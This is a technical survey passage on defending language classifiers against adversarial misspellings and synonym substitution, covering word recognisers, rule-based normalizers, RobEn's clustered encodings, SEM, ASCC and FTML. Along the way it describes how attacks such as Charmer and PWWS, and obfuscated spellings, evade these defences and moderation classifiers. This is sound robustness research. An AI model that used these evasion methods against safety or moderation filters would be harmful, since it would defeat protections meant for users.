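The spelling lookup that beat LOVE on three of four datasets replaces each corrupted word with a known one instead of imitating vectors. Several other defences also convert the many spellings of a word into one standard form before the text reaches the embedding table. Most of them are designed to recover the word the writer meant, but RobEn, by Jones and colleagues, is designed only to map a word and its typos to the same form.

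### Restoring words before classification

*Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) puts a word recogniser in front of the classifier. The recogniser outputs ordinary text, which BERT's tokenizer and embedding table process, so the classifier can stay frozen. Training the recogniser requires no labels because a program misspells clean sentences and the recogniser learns to predict the original words.

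The recogniser receives each word in a "semi-character" form with three parts: the first letter, the last letter, and a count of each letter in between. The training text has 66 different characters, so each part takes 66 numbers and a word takes 198. The words "beautiful" and "beuatiful" produce the same 198 numbers, so swapping inner letters does not change the input. Adding, dropping or replacing an inner letter changes only one or two of the counts. A bidirectional LSTM then processes the whole sentence and chooses one of 10,000 vocabulary words for each position, so it can use context to decide between similar words.

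This design follows psycholinguistic work showing that people can read words with jumbled inner letters if the first and last letters stay in place. Pruthi and colleagues therefore let the attacker add, drop, swap or replace only inner letters, and exclude common function words and words of fewer than four letters. These edits leave the meaning largely intact. In a small check with human readers, 48 of 50 successfully attacked reviews kept their sentiment, compared with 49 of 50 unaltered ones.

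The film reviews contain over 16,000 different words, so the recogniser often meets one outside its vocabulary and outputs "unknown". Pruthi and colleagues tried three fallback rules:

- pass the word through as written, typo included
- replace it with a neutral word, "a", which is about equally common in positive and negative reviews
- ask a second recogniser, trained on a larger collection of reviews with a vocabulary of about 78,000 words

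The word error rates below come from reviews with a random typo in every eligible word. The other columns give BERT's accuracy on SST reviews when the attacker chooses the edits. All figures are percentages.

| Defence | Word errors | Clean accuracy | One edit per review | Two edits per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 |
| adversarial training | – | 89.6 | 47.0 | 20.2 |
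| off-the-shelf spell checker | 11.2 | 89.0 | 67.0 | 55.0 |
| recogniser, pass through | 10.2 | 89.8 | 68.0 | 58.5 |
| recogniser, second recogniser | 6.9 | 89.3 | 73.0 | 67.5 |
| recogniser, neutral word | 10.6 | 88.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 |

For a single edit, the attack tries every permitted change, so that column shows true robust accuracy under these narrow rules. For two edits, the attack keeps the most damaging first edit and searches only for the second, so the last column is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

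The second recogniser makes by far the fewest errors, yet the neutral word gives the best protection. Pruthi and colleagues explain this with a quantity they call sensitivity. Take a sentence $s$ and $n$ altered versions of it, and count how many different inputs the classifier receives after the recogniser has processed them all:

$$\text{sensitivity}=\mathbb{E}_s\left[\frac{\text{number of different inputs}}{n}\right]$$

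Each different input gives the attacker another chance to find one that the classifier gets wrong. With BERT behind the recogniser, sensitivity is 30.3 percent if unknown words pass through unchanged, 14.7 percent if they go to the second recogniser, and 11.3 percent if the neutral word replaces them. This also explains why BERT did worse under attack than a much simpler classifier with a vocabulary of whole words, whose accuracy fell only from 79.2 to 58.6 percent. The simpler model turns nearly every typo in "beautiful" into the same unknown-word token, while BERT splits each one into a different series of fragments.

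The neutral rule has low sensitivity, but replacing a word with "a" loses the information the word carried. On 200 examples from MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same, the rule cut clean accuracy from 89.0 to 84.0 percent, partly because it erased correctly spelt names. Passing words through did not reduce clean accuracy. It was more accurate than the neutral rule under one edit (84.5 against 82.5 percent) but slightly less accurate under two (81.5 against 82.5).

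Correcting the text first is still an unreliable defence for much larger models. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added neighbouring-key typos to one in every ten words. GPT-5.4's average score on four reasoning tests fell from 90.8 to 81.5 percent, and from 90.5 to 75.8 percent in its thinking mode. On smaller open models, neither spell-checking nor rewriting the prompt with a language model helped consistently. Using Llama-3.3-70B as the rewriter recovered all the lost accuracy in one of four conditions and none in the other three.

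They also built a repair step that detects broken words from their tokens and substitutes the closest vocabulary word. It restored the right word 67 to 70 percent of the time, but accuracy did not improve significantly in any of eight combinations of model and task. A wrong correction can do more harm than the typo, because it changes the meaning and removes the broken word that would have revealed the error. Some typos leave no broken word to detect, such as one that turns 48 into 84 in an arithmetic problem. The typos were random, so the tests concern reliability more than security, but an attacker could exploit the same weaknesses.

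### Reversing known tricks by rule

Some alterations leave a clear trace, and simple rules can undo them. *Adversarial Text Normalization* (Bitton, Pavlova and Evtimov, 2022) presents Meta's Adversarial Text Normalizer, a program that cleans up text before tokenization and needs no training. It maps decorative letters and foreign lookalikes to plain ones and removes invisible characters. If a word contains too many punctuation marks and isn't a web address, the program removes them and rejoins the letters. It also uses a list of commonly censored offensive words to turn "k!ll" back into "kill".

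A hate-speech classifier scored 80.3 on unaltered text. Invisible characters reduced its score to 46.9, and the normalizer restored it to 80.4. The normalizer also raised the score from 50.4 to 78.9 on text in decorative fonts, but only from 50.7 to 56.4 on text with inserted punctuation. It deliberately leaves ordinary typos alone, so the score on those barely changed (61.8 to 61.7). Bitton and colleagues also asked security specialists to write texts that would evade the normalizer, and gave them its code halfway through the session. On the 98 texts the specialists produced, the normalizer raised the average score of five classifiers only from 39.5 to 41.3, because many of the texts relied on typos or on keyboard symbols, such as "@" for "a", that its rules don't change.

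A developer who cleans the training text also has to clean the text the model receives in use. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) reports this for a detector of AI-generated text. Unicode normalisation restored the original text exactly after attacks with lookalike letters, invisible spaces or altered whitespace. But a detector trained on normalised text and given raw text lost 12.8 or 15.8 points under attack, depending on its other features. The six other configurations each lost less than 3.4 points.

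A typo usually can't be traced back to a single word. "Aut" could be "at" with an extra letter or "aunt" with one missing, so a rule that always corrects it to the same word will sometimes be wrong.

### One code for words that share typos

Jones and colleagues accept this ambiguity in RobEn, which sorts words into clusters and replaces every word, and every typo of it, with a cluster's code. The classifier receives only the code, so it cannot distinguish between members of the same cluster. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for robots that follow written instructions. The strongest preprocessing defence mapped each instruction to the nearest entry on a list of approved commands, but it can misinterpret a valid command that is not on the list.

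A RobEn classifier has two parts. The encoding function $\alpha$ turns a text into codes, and a model $g$, such as BERT, predicts the label from the codes:

$$f_\alpha(x)=g(\alpha(x)),\qquad \alpha(x)=[\pi(x_1),\pi(x_2),\dots,\pi(x_L)]$$

Here $x_1,\dots,x_L$ are the words of the text, and $\pi$ encodes each word independently of its neighbours. The vocabulary is the 100,000 most frequent words in a large corpus of American English that also appear in GloVe, a table of word vectors. Each cluster's code is its most frequent word, because BERT already has a useful vector for that word.

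If a string is not in the vocabulary, $\pi$ looks for vocabulary words that one permitted edit could turn into that string, and outputs the code of the most frequent one. If there is no such word, it outputs the mask token, which marks a missing word in BERT's original training. With these rules for encoding typos, the remaining problem is to choose good clusters.

Jones and colleagues want an encoding to have both stability and fidelity. Stability means that all typos of a word map to few different codes. Fidelity means that different words keep different codes, so that the model can still tell them apart. These properties conflict. A single code for the entire vocabulary would be perfectly stable but useless, and a separate code for every string would preserve everything but offer no protection.

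To measure stability, let $B(w)$ be the set of permitted typos of the word $w$, including $w$ itself, and let $B_\pi(w)$ be the set of codes that they produce. Let $\rho(w)$ be the word's share of all word occurrences. For a clustering $C$ of $N$ words,

$$\text{Stab}(C)=-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\rho(w_i)\,|B_\pi(w_i)|$$

The best possible value is −1, which means every word has exactly one code however the attacker misspells it. The rule for unknown strings helps here. "Aet" could come from "at" or "abet", and giving it the code of "at" protects "at", which is far more common, but leaves "abet" less protected.

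One way to reach −1 is to connect any two words that share a typo and put all connected words in the same cluster. Jones and colleagues call the results connected-component encodings. The drawback is that connections form chains. "At" and "about" have no typo in common, but each shares one with "abet", so all three get the same code.

To measure what such merging costs, Jones and colleagues give word $i$ a vector $\vec v_i$ with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. The centre of cluster $C_j$ is the average of its words' vectors, weighted by frequency. If $R_j$ is the combined frequency of all words in the cluster, the centre is

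$$\vec\mu_j=\sum_{w_i\in C_j}\frac{\rho(w_i)}{R_j}\,\vec v_i$$

Fidelity then depends on how far each word lies from the centre of its own cluster, $\vec\mu_{c(i)}$:

$$\text{Fid}(C)=-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\rho(w_i)\,\lVert\vec v_i-\vec\mu_{c(i)}\rVert^2$$

The maximum score is 0, reached when every word has its own cluster. Words are weighted by frequency because the model learns in training to treat a code like its most common member. Adding a rare word to a frequent word's cluster therefore lowers the score only slightly, while merging two frequent words lowers it a lot.

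A weight $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 combines the two measures:

$$\Phi(C)=\gamma\,\text{Fid}(C)+(1-\gamma)\,\text{Stab}(C)$$

Jones and colleagues write in places that they minimise $\Phi$, but with these signs a higher value is better. Checking every possible clustering of 100,000 words is infeasible, so they use agglomerative clustering, which starts with each word in its own cluster. At each step, the algorithm considers pairs of clusters that contain words that share a typo, and merges the pair that improves $\Phi$ most. It stops when no merger would improve $\Phi$.

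### The calculation for five words

Jones and colleagues illustrate the method with "at", "aunt", "about", "abet" and "abrupt". These words share typos as follows (some pairs share others as well):

| Typo | Possible originals |
|---|---|
| aut | at, aunt |
| aet | at, abet |
| auet | aunt, abet |
| abot | abet, about |
| abrut | about, abrupt |

Suppose, with invented frequencies, that "at" makes up 50 percent of the text, "about" 40, "aunt" 5, "abrupt" 3 and "abet" 2.

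The connected-component method puts all five words in one cluster. Every typo then leads to the same code, so $\text{Stab}=-1$. The centre of the cluster is $(0.50, 0.40, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02)$, with the words in order of frequency. The squared distance from "at" to this centre is

$$(1-0.50)^2+0.40^2+0.05^2+0.03^2+0.02^2=0.414$$

The same calculation gives 0.614 for "about", 1.314 for "aunt", 1.354 for "abrupt" and 1.374 for "abet". Weighting these distances by frequency and adding them up gives $\text{Fid}=-0.586$. The largest contribution comes from "about", which is common and no longer has its own form.

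Now put "at", "aunt" and "abet" in one cluster and "about" and "abrupt" in another. Four of the words still have only one code each. "Abet" has two, because the attacker can turn it into "abot", which takes the code of the more frequent "about". Therefore

$$\text{Stab}=-(0.98\times1+0.02\times2)=-1.02$$

The first cluster now contributes 0.126 to the weighted distances and the second 0.056, so $\text{Fid}=-0.182$. Giving up a little stability has greatly improved fidelity.

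With five separate clusters, fidelity is perfect, but "aunt" and "abrupt" have two codes each and "abet" has four.

| Clustering | Stab | Fid | $\Phi$ at $\gamma=0$ | $\Phi$ at $\gamma=0.3$ | $\Phi$ at $\gamma=0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all five words together | −1.00 | −0.586 | −1.000 | −0.876 | −0.752 |
| at, aunt, abet / about, abrupt | −1.02 | −0.182 | −1.020 | −0.769 | −0.517 |
| five separate words | −1.14 | 0 | −1.140 | −0.798 | −0.456 |

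Of these three clusterings, the single cluster scores highest if $\gamma$ is below about 0.05, the separate words if it is above about 0.40, and the two clusters in between. With the two clusters, "her aunt wrote about an abrupt change" would become "her at wrote about an about change", assuming the other words keep their own codes. That is hard for a human to follow, but a classifier can learn from many such sentences which codes go with which labels.

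### Why the robust accuracy is exact

Because $\pi$ encodes each word separately, the number of encodings an attacker can reach is the product of the numbers for the individual words:

$$|B_\alpha(x)|=\prod_{i=1}^{L}|B_\pi(x_i)|$$

Under the two-cluster scheme above, a text that contains "abet" twice has four possible encodings if each of its other words has only one code. The text may have millions of permitted misspellings, but each produces one of those four encodings. Running the classifier on all four therefore covers every permitted attack, and some combination of permitted typos can fool it on that text if and only if at least one of the four answers is wrong.

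This calculation is practical on real data. With agglomerative clusters, 66 percent of SST-2 reviews have only one possible encoding, compared with 25 percent of texts in RTE, a collection of longer reasoning problems. Most texts in both sets have fewer than nine encodings. Jones and colleagues count an example as a failure if it has more than 10,000 encodings, which happens in 0.009 percent of cases.

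The method also works for a classifier of any size, since it only has to run the classifier, not analyse its layers. Other methods with guarantees calculate how far an altered input can shift each layer's output. Those bounds loosen as networks get deeper, and Jones and colleagues note that they are useless for BERT.

RobEn also covers typos that are real words. "Form" is a permitted typo of "from", so the code of "form" belongs to $B_\pi(\text{from})$. Either the two words share a code, or the test includes both codes. MockingBERT would usually treat "form" as the intended word.

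The guarantee applies to texts whose correct spelling is known. A moderation service receives only the altered text, so it may assume the wrong original word. Robust accuracy on a test set estimates how often the service will be right under the worst permitted typos, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular answer is right.

### Results on six language tasks

Jones and colleagues tested RobEn on six tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. SST-2 consists of film reviews. In MRPC and QQP, the model judges whether two sentences or questions mean the same thing. In MNLI and RTE, it judges whether one text follows from another, and in QNLI, whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The attacker may make one edit in every word, including short ones. The baseline was the recogniser of Pruthi and colleagues with the neutral-word rule, here called the typo corrector.

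| Task | BERT, clean | BERT, attacked | Typo corrector, clean | Typo corrector, attacked | RobEn, clean | RobEn, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 93.8 | 8.7 | 89.6 | 53.2 | 83.1 | 80.7 |
| MRPC | 87.7 | 10.0 | 80.9 | 30.1 | 83.8 | 80.9 |
| QQP | 91.3 | 17.4 | 87.6 | 52.0 | 85.0 | 81.4 |
| MNLI | 84.6 | 0.7 | 75.9 | 23.0 | 69.1 | 62.8 |
| QNLI | 88.6 | 0.7 | 80.5 | 32.3 | 76.6 | 71.9 |
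| RTE | 71.1 | 1.8 | 54.9 | 21.3 | 59.2 | 49.8 |
| Average | 86.2 | 6.6 | 78.2 | 35.3 | 76.1 | 71.3 |

RobEn's figures are for agglomerative clusters. Its average robust accuracy is exactly computed at 71.3 percent, 36 points above the typo corrector's accuracy under attack. The corrector's figure comes from a beam search, so it is only an upper bound on its robust accuracy. Under the same search, RobEn's accuracy is 73.4 percent, about two points above its exact value.

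The corrector protects SST-2 less well here than in the original tests, where it kept 75.0 percent accuracy against a single edit. Allowing an edit in every word lowered its accuracy to 53.2 percent. RobEn's robust accuracy against all such edits is 80.7 percent, higher than the corrector's accuracy against one. On every task, however, at least one attack that alters only four words per text is enough to lower RobEn's accuracy to the robust figure.

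On clean text, RobEn scores an average of 10.1 points lower than plain BERT, with losses ranging from 3.9 points on MRPC to 15.5 on MNLI. Deciding whether one sentence follows from another can depend on a single word, so merging words probably hurts more there than in sentiment analysis, where several words often express the same sentiment. On RTE, which has two possible answers, a robust accuracy of 49.8 percent is no better than guessing.

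The weight $\gamma$ controls this tradeoff. On SST-2, setting $\gamma=0$, which gives connected components, produces 80.6 percent clean accuracy and 80.1 percent robust accuracy. The gap is small because nearly every typo maps to the same code as the original word, and what remains comes from words outside the vocabulary. At $\gamma=0.3$, clean accuracy rises to 83.1 percent and robust accuracy to 80.7 percent. Robust accuracy can rise even though stability falls, because an attack lowers accuracy only when the model classified the original input correctly. As $\gamma$ increases further, clean accuracy keeps rising, but the gap grows faster, so robust accuracy declines.

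Jones and colleagues chose 0.3 because it gave the best robust accuracy on held-out SST-2 reviews, then used the same clusters for all six tasks. The results support their claim that one set of encodings can serve many tasks, although the setting isn't the best for every task. On QQP, connected components reach 82.2 percent robust accuracy and agglomerative clusters 81.4. Averaged over the six tasks, agglomerative clusters beat connected components by 3.4 points on clean text and 1.3 points in robust accuracy.

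The loss in clean accuracy also depends on which changes the attacker may make. In a separate experiment, Jones and colleagues let the attacker rearrange all the inner letters of each word but not add, remove or replace any. This reduced plain BERT's accuracy to 15.7 percent. They then built connected-component clusters for this attack, which in effect identify a word by its first letter, its last letter and the sorted letters in between, much like the semi-character input of the typo corrector. Few words share all three. Clean and robust accuracy were both 81.4 percent, only 4.8 points below BERT's clean accuracy.

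### Edits outside the guarantee

RobEn's guarantee holds for one edit per word, made with lowercase letters, with the first and last letters unchanged. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, examined what happens when an attacker ignores these limits. Their attack, Charmer, finds the positions where a change does the most damage, tries all available characters there, keeps the most damaging change and repeats, up to ten times per review. They tested it on SST-2 under five restrictions, then dropped one restriction at a time. The table gives the percentage of correctly classified reviews that the model misclassified after the attack.

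| Restriction dropped | Typo corrector | RobEn |
|---|---|---|
| none | 70.3 | 1.0 |
| words under four letters are off limits | 74.6 | 1.0 |
| no word may change twice | 74.1 | 5.5 |
| last letters must stay | 93.9 | 71.7 |
| first letters must stay | 98.6 | 88.9 |
| only lowercase English letters | 99.2 | 98.1 |

RobEn works as Jones and colleagues promised when attacks follow the restrictions, and it handles repeated edits to a word better than its guarantee requires. But it can fail almost completely against attacks that break them. With all five restrictions removed, the attack succeeded on every review against both defences. Abad Rocamora and colleagues conclude that such defences give a false sense of robustness.

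A likely reason for the collapse is that RobEn's encoding function replaces strings it doesn't recognise with the mask token. No permitted edit turns a vocabulary word into "terr1ble", for example, so an attacker can use such spellings to delete the words that matter most. Changing a first letter can have the same effect or move the word into the wrong cluster. Splitting or joining words at spaces also falls outside the guarantee.

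Jones and colleagues' method allows a developer to define a larger set of permitted edits and build new clusters for it. This may work well for some attacks, and a normalizer could remove lookalike symbols first. Edits to the first letter are harder to accommodate because "bat", "cat" and "hat" would then all share typos, many clusters would merge, and fidelity would fall. A guarantee that covers more edits is therefore likely to lower accuracy on clean text further, though nobody has measured by how much for the restrictions in the table.

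The rule of one letter per edit also assumes an alphabet like English. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Korean writers type individual letters, called jamo, which the computer combines into syllable blocks. A mistyped jamo changes part of a block, which correction methods based on whole visible characters don't model. Clusters for Korean would need their own definition of a typo.

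RobEn also ignores context. It encodes "aut" the same way in "my aut and uncle" and "look aut me", although a human can easily tell the two apart. Jones and colleagues consider encodings that use context promising. However, if a word's code depended on its neighbours, an edit to one word could change the codes of others. Counting the possible encodings word by word would then no longer work, and robust accuracy would be much harder to calculate exactly.

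Finally, RobEn can't simply be placed in front of a finished classifier, as the typo corrector can, because it requires fine-tuning BERT for each task. Jones and colleagues suggest that the same framework extends to clusters of synonyms, which would also require retraining. All their tests involve classification, where the output is a label. A chatbot would also have trouble quoting a sentence or repeating a customer's name, because when two words share a code, the model receives the same code whichever one the user typed.

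## Can robust word vectors resist synonym substitution?

A spelling defence can't detect an attack that changes "a creative film" to "an inventive movie", because every word is spelled correctly. In *Towards Trustworthy NLP* (2023), Ge, Hu and Zhao tested Pruthi and colleagues' word recogniser in front of BERT on SST-2. TextBugger, an attack that mixes misspellings with synonyms, cut accuracy from 90.1 to 28.1 percent, and the recogniser brought it back to 76.8. PWWS, which uses only synonyms and starts with the words that most affect the classifier, cut accuracy to 33.5 percent, and the recogniser raised it only to 47.6. RobEn has the same weakness, since it gives "film" and "movie" separate codes because they share no typos.

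A defence against synonym substitution has to give similar vectors to words that an attacker can swap, but keep antonyms such as "good" and "bad" apart. Ordinary word vectors don't do this reliably, because antonyms occur in similar sentences and often get similar vectors. Most studies therefore take their synonym lists from GloVe vectors after "counter-fitting", a procedure that pulls known synonyms together and pushes known antonyms apart. A word's synonyms are its $k$ nearest neighbours in that space, provided they lie within a distance $\delta$. Common settings are $k=8$ and $\delta=0.5$.

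In such lists, two words can share a synonym without being synonyms themselves. "Film" can stand for "picture" and "picture" for "photo", but "film" and "photo" are rarely interchangeable. Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, tried merging all words connected by any chain of substitutions. No permitted swap can then change the model's input, so accuracy on IMDB is the same with or without an attack, but it is only 71.3 percent, compared with 88.5 percent for an undefended model on clean reviews. RobEn's connected components also merge words linked only through such chains.

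### One code for each cluster of synonyms

The Synonym Encoding Method (SEM) merges words more selectively. In *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019) place an encoder before the model's input layer to replace each word with the code of its cluster. They then train the model as usual on the encoded text. To build the clusters, the algorithm goes through the vocabulary from the most to the least frequent word. A word without a code takes the code of its closest synonym that has one, or becomes its own code if no synonym does. The algorithm then gives the same code to all of the word's synonyms that still lack one.

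The order matters, as an invented example shows. Suppose the lists pair "movie" with "film", "film" with "picture", and "picture" with "photo".

| Order of frequency | Resulting codes |
|---|---|
| movie, film, picture, photo | all four become "movie" |
| movie, photo, film, picture | movie and film become "movie"; photo and picture become "photo" |

The first order turns "photo album" into "movie album". The second order avoids this, but an attacker can still change the input by replacing "film" with "picture". When Wang and colleagues shuffled the vocabulary instead of sorting it by frequency, SEM protected the model much less, though still more than adversarial training did.

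In their tests, with $k=10$ and $\delta=0.5$, SEM appears to protect BERT almost completely. It lowers accuracy on clean IMDB reviews from 92.3 to 89.5 percent, but raises accuracy under each of three synonym attacks to 89.3 percent, from between 24.5 and 40.7 percent without it. A small convolutional network (CNN), which detects short patterns of neighbouring words, improves from at most 13.3 percent under the same attacks but still reaches only 66.4 to 71.8 percent.

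To address the concern that merging erases fine distinctions, Wang and colleagues replaced 10 percent of the words in news articles with arbitrary dictionary words. An ordinary CNN's accuracy in sorting the articles by topic fell by only 2.4 percent. This suggests that merging does little harm to topic classification, where many words in an article reveal its topic. The result is weak evidence about tasks such as MNLI, where RobEn's merging lowered the score by 15.5 points. *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding* (2020) objects instead that a model with a fixed mapping trains on only one version of each text, which is too restrictive when the encoded test texts lie far from the training examples.

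SEM did worse in a later retest. In *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks*, Yang, Wang and He (2022) let the attacker choose among eight synonyms per word; they report that the original tests allowed four. BERT with SEM scored 72.3 percent under PWWS, down from 89.3. A longer list probably contains more pairs that fall into different clusters, like "film" and "picture" above. All three researchers also worked on the SEM paper, so hostility to the method is unlikely to explain the lower score.

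### Training on the worst point between synonyms

Dong and colleagues' method, ASCC-defense (adversarial sparse convex combination), keeps a separate vector for each word and trains the model to tolerate the differences between synonyms. By their count, an average IMDB review has $6^{108}$ permitted versions (about $10^{84}$), too many to train on. Random samples don't help much either, because they rarely include the hard cases. Under attack on IMDB, a model trained on random combinations was 46 points less accurate than one trained with ASCC-defense.

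ASCC replaces the list of substitutes with a continuous region, in which gradients can guide the search. The region is the convex hull of the substitutes' vectors, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. For three words it is a triangle, including the inside. Earlier methods used a ball or a box with sides parallel to the axes, and both include a lot of empty space. When Dong and colleagues projected the GloVe vectors onto a plane, the hull's area averaged 29.2 percent of the smallest enclosing box's and 8.4 percent of the smallest enclosing ball's. Training on the larger shapes is partly wasted on inputs that no attacker can produce.

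Let $s_{ij}$ be the $j$-th permitted choice for word $i$, with the word itself among the choices, and let $v$ give each word its vector. Any point in the hull is a weighted average:

$$\hat v(x_i)=\sum_j w_{ij}\,v(s_{ij}),\qquad w_{ij}=\frac{e^{\hat w_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{\hat w_{im}}}$$

The second formula makes the weights positive and sum to 1 for any $\hat w$, so the search can adjust $\hat w$ freely without leaving the hull. The search takes ten gradient steps towards the combination that harms the model most.

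Most points in the hull are not words. A blend of 40 percent "movie", 30 percent "film" and 30 percent "picture" may be harmful, but no attacker can type it. ASCC therefore subtracts a penalty based on entropy, which is low when one weight dominates:

$$H(w_i)=-\sum_j w_{ij}\log w_{ij}$$

The blend just described has an entropy of about 1.09, while weights of 98, 1 and 1 percent give about 0.11, so the penalty steers the search towards the corners of the hull, where the real words are. A CNN trained this way scored 61.6 percent under PWWS without the penalty and 75.7 percent with it.

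Write $\theta$ for the weights of the downstream layers, $\phi$ for the word vectors and $L$ for the number of words. The full training objective is

$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\hat w}\;-\log p(y\mid v(x))+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid v(x))\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid \hat v(x))\big)-\frac{\alpha}{L}\sum_i H(w_i)\right]$$

The first term rewards correct answers on clean text. The KL divergence measures how far the predicted probabilities move when the worst point replaces the original vectors. Dong and colleagues set $\alpha=10$ and $\beta=4$.

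This training also changes the word vectors. The worst point is a weighted mixture of the substitutes' vectors, so each correction moves every one of them in proportion to its weight. In the older ball method, the harmful nudge is in an arbitrary direction not tied to any other word, and the correction changes only the vector of the word in the text.

On IMDB, an LSTM trained with ASCC-defense scored 82.5 percent on clean reviews. Under a genetic attack, which repeatedly mutates and recombines a population of altered reviews, it scored 79.0 percent, compared with 1.0 percent for the undefended LSTM. That attack used a language model to filter out unnatural substitutions, and without the filter accuracy was 76.7 percent. These attack accuracies are upper bounds on robust accuracy, because a stronger attack could lower them, whereas the 71.3 percent from merging everything is a true robust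 accuracy for the same kind of list. ASCC-defense clearly preserves clean accuracy better than merging does, but its advantage in robustness is at most 5.4 points. BERT lost more clean accuracy with the defense, falling from 92.2 to 77.5 percent, while its accuracy under the genetic attack rose from 16.4 to 70.2 percent.

### Pulling synonyms together

Fast Triplet Metric Learning (FTML), the method that Yang and colleagues propose, works on the distances between vectors directly and needs no search for worst cases. For a word $w$ with synonyms $S(w)$ and a set $N$ of words drawn at random from the dictionary, its loss is

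$$\ell(w)=\frac{1}{|S(w)|}\sum_{w'\in S(w)}\lVert v(w)-v(w')\rVert-\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{\tilde w\in N}\min\big(\lVert v(w)-v(\tilde w)\rVert,\,m\big)+m$$

The first average pulls synonyms closer, and the second pushes other words away until they reach the distance $m$, called the margin. Yang and colleagues set the margin at 0.7 times the average distance between words before training, or about 6 for GloVe. They average this loss over the words of a text and add it to the ordinary classification loss.

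As an invented example, let "film" have the synonyms "movie" at distance 2 and "picture" at distance 4, and let the random words be "bank" at distance 5 and "green" at distance 9. With a margin of 6, "green" counts as 6, and

$$\ell=\frac{2+4}{2}-\frac{5+6}{2}+6=3.5$$

If training moves "movie" to 0.5, "picture" to 1.5 and "bank" to 6.5, the loss falls to $1-6+6=1$. Moving "green" further away would not reduce the loss.

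Without the push between non-synonyms, chains of synonyms would draw unrelated words together, as they do in SEM. Clean accuracy was lowest when Yang and colleagues set the margin to zero. They attributed this to words with several meanings drawing unrelated groups together. For example, "substantial" belongs to two sets of synonyms, and SEM has to assign it to one and separate it from the other. After FTML training with the normal margin, "substantial" lay on average 0.0004 from the words in one set, 3.85 from those in the other and 6.69 from an unrelated group.

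Synonyms whose vectors are only 0.0004 apart are practically merged. Nothing in the triplet loss keeps synonyms apart, since its first term is smallest when their vectors coincide. Only the classification loss can push them apart. FTML's advantage over SEM therefore seems to come mostly from how it handles words like "substantial", which can be close to two groups of synonyms at once, and less from preserving shades of meaning within a group.

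FTML needs one vector per word, but BERT's WordPiece tokenizer splits many words into several tokens. Yang and colleagues therefore added whole words to the vocabulary and initialized each one's vector to the average of its pieces' vectors, so on BERT the method changes the tokenizer too. The vocabulary grew from 30,522 to 59,734 entries, which added about 22 million parameters to the embedding table. Clean accuracy on IMDB fell only from 92.4 to 91.3 percent, and accuracy under the PWWS attack rose from 16.6 to 81.2 percent.

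### The vectors on their own

Both ASCC-defense and FTML train the vectors and the downstream layers together, so these results don't show which part provides the protection. Each team therefore ran a second experiment, in which they froze the finished vectors in a new model and trained the rest of it normally, with no other defence. The table gives accuracy on IMDB in percent. The attack settings differ between the two studies, so each result is best compared with the GloVe or BERT baseline from the same study.

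| Study | New model | Frozen vectors | Clean | Genetic attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | LSTM | GloVe | 88.5 | 7.9 |
| | LSTM | ASCC, from an LSTM | 84.1 | 73.4 |
| | CNN | GloVe | 86.4 | 8.6 |
| | CNN | ASCC, from a CNN | 84.2 | 72.0 |
| | CNN | ASCC, from an LSTM | 78.5 | 71.9 |
| Yang and colleagues | LSTM | GloVe | 89.4 | 4.0 |
| | LSTM | FTML, from an LSTM | 87.8 | 81.0 |
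| | LSTM | FTML, from a CNN | 87.9 | 80.8 |
| | CNN | GloVe | 89.3 | 2.8 |
| | CNN | FTML, from a CNN | 87.3 | 80.7 |
| | CNN | FTML, from an LSTM | 87.0 | 79.6 |
| | BERT | BERT's own | 92.5 | 12.6 |
| | BERT | FTML, from BERT | 90.3 | 80.4 |

With ASCC's vectors, an ordinary LSTM reaches 73.4 percent accuracy under attack, compared with 7.9 percent with GloVe. Full ASCC-defense reaches 79.0 percent, so the vectors alone account for roughly nine tenths of the improvement over GloVe. FTML's vectors work as well in a new model as in the one that produced them.

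The vectors also transfer between architectures. An LSTM and a CNN combine word vectors in different ways, yet FTML's vectors lose about a point at most when moved from one to the other. ASCC's vectors keep their protection when moved from an LSTM to a CNN, but their clean accuracy is 5.7 points lower than that of vectors trained for a CNN, so they seem to be partly specific to the network they were trained with.

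### Is the weakness in the vectors?

Dong and colleagues conclude that the vulnerability of language models relates "significantly" to their word vectors. Yang and colleagues go further and attribute it to similar inputs having dissimilar representations. The frozen tests support the narrower claim that repairing the vectors is enough to stop most of these attacks. It is harder to tell whether the vectors were at fault, because an attack requires both a change in the input and a network that is too sensitive to that change.

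A formula from Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, makes the two factors explicit. Let $\delta_j$ be the change that a substitution makes to the $j$-th number entering the network $F$, and let $M_{ij}$ be the greatest sensitivity of output $i$ to that number. Then

$$|F_i(x')-F_i(x)|\le\sum_j M_{ij}\,|\delta_j|$$

FTML makes $\delta$ small by moving synonyms' vectors together. Bouri and Saoud instead make $M$ small by penalizing the sensitivity of the layers after the embedding layer during training. On IMDB, their bidirectional LSTM scored 89.6 percent on clean reviews, 76.8 under PWWS and 77.8 under the genetic attack. Yang and colleagues report 87.2, 79.0 and 79.2 for FTML, with the same settings for the synonym list. The two methods change different parts of the model but give similar protection, which suggests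 that the vectors are not the only source of the problem. Repairing the vectors has the practical advantage that another model can reuse them, which is not possible with a less sensitive LSTM.

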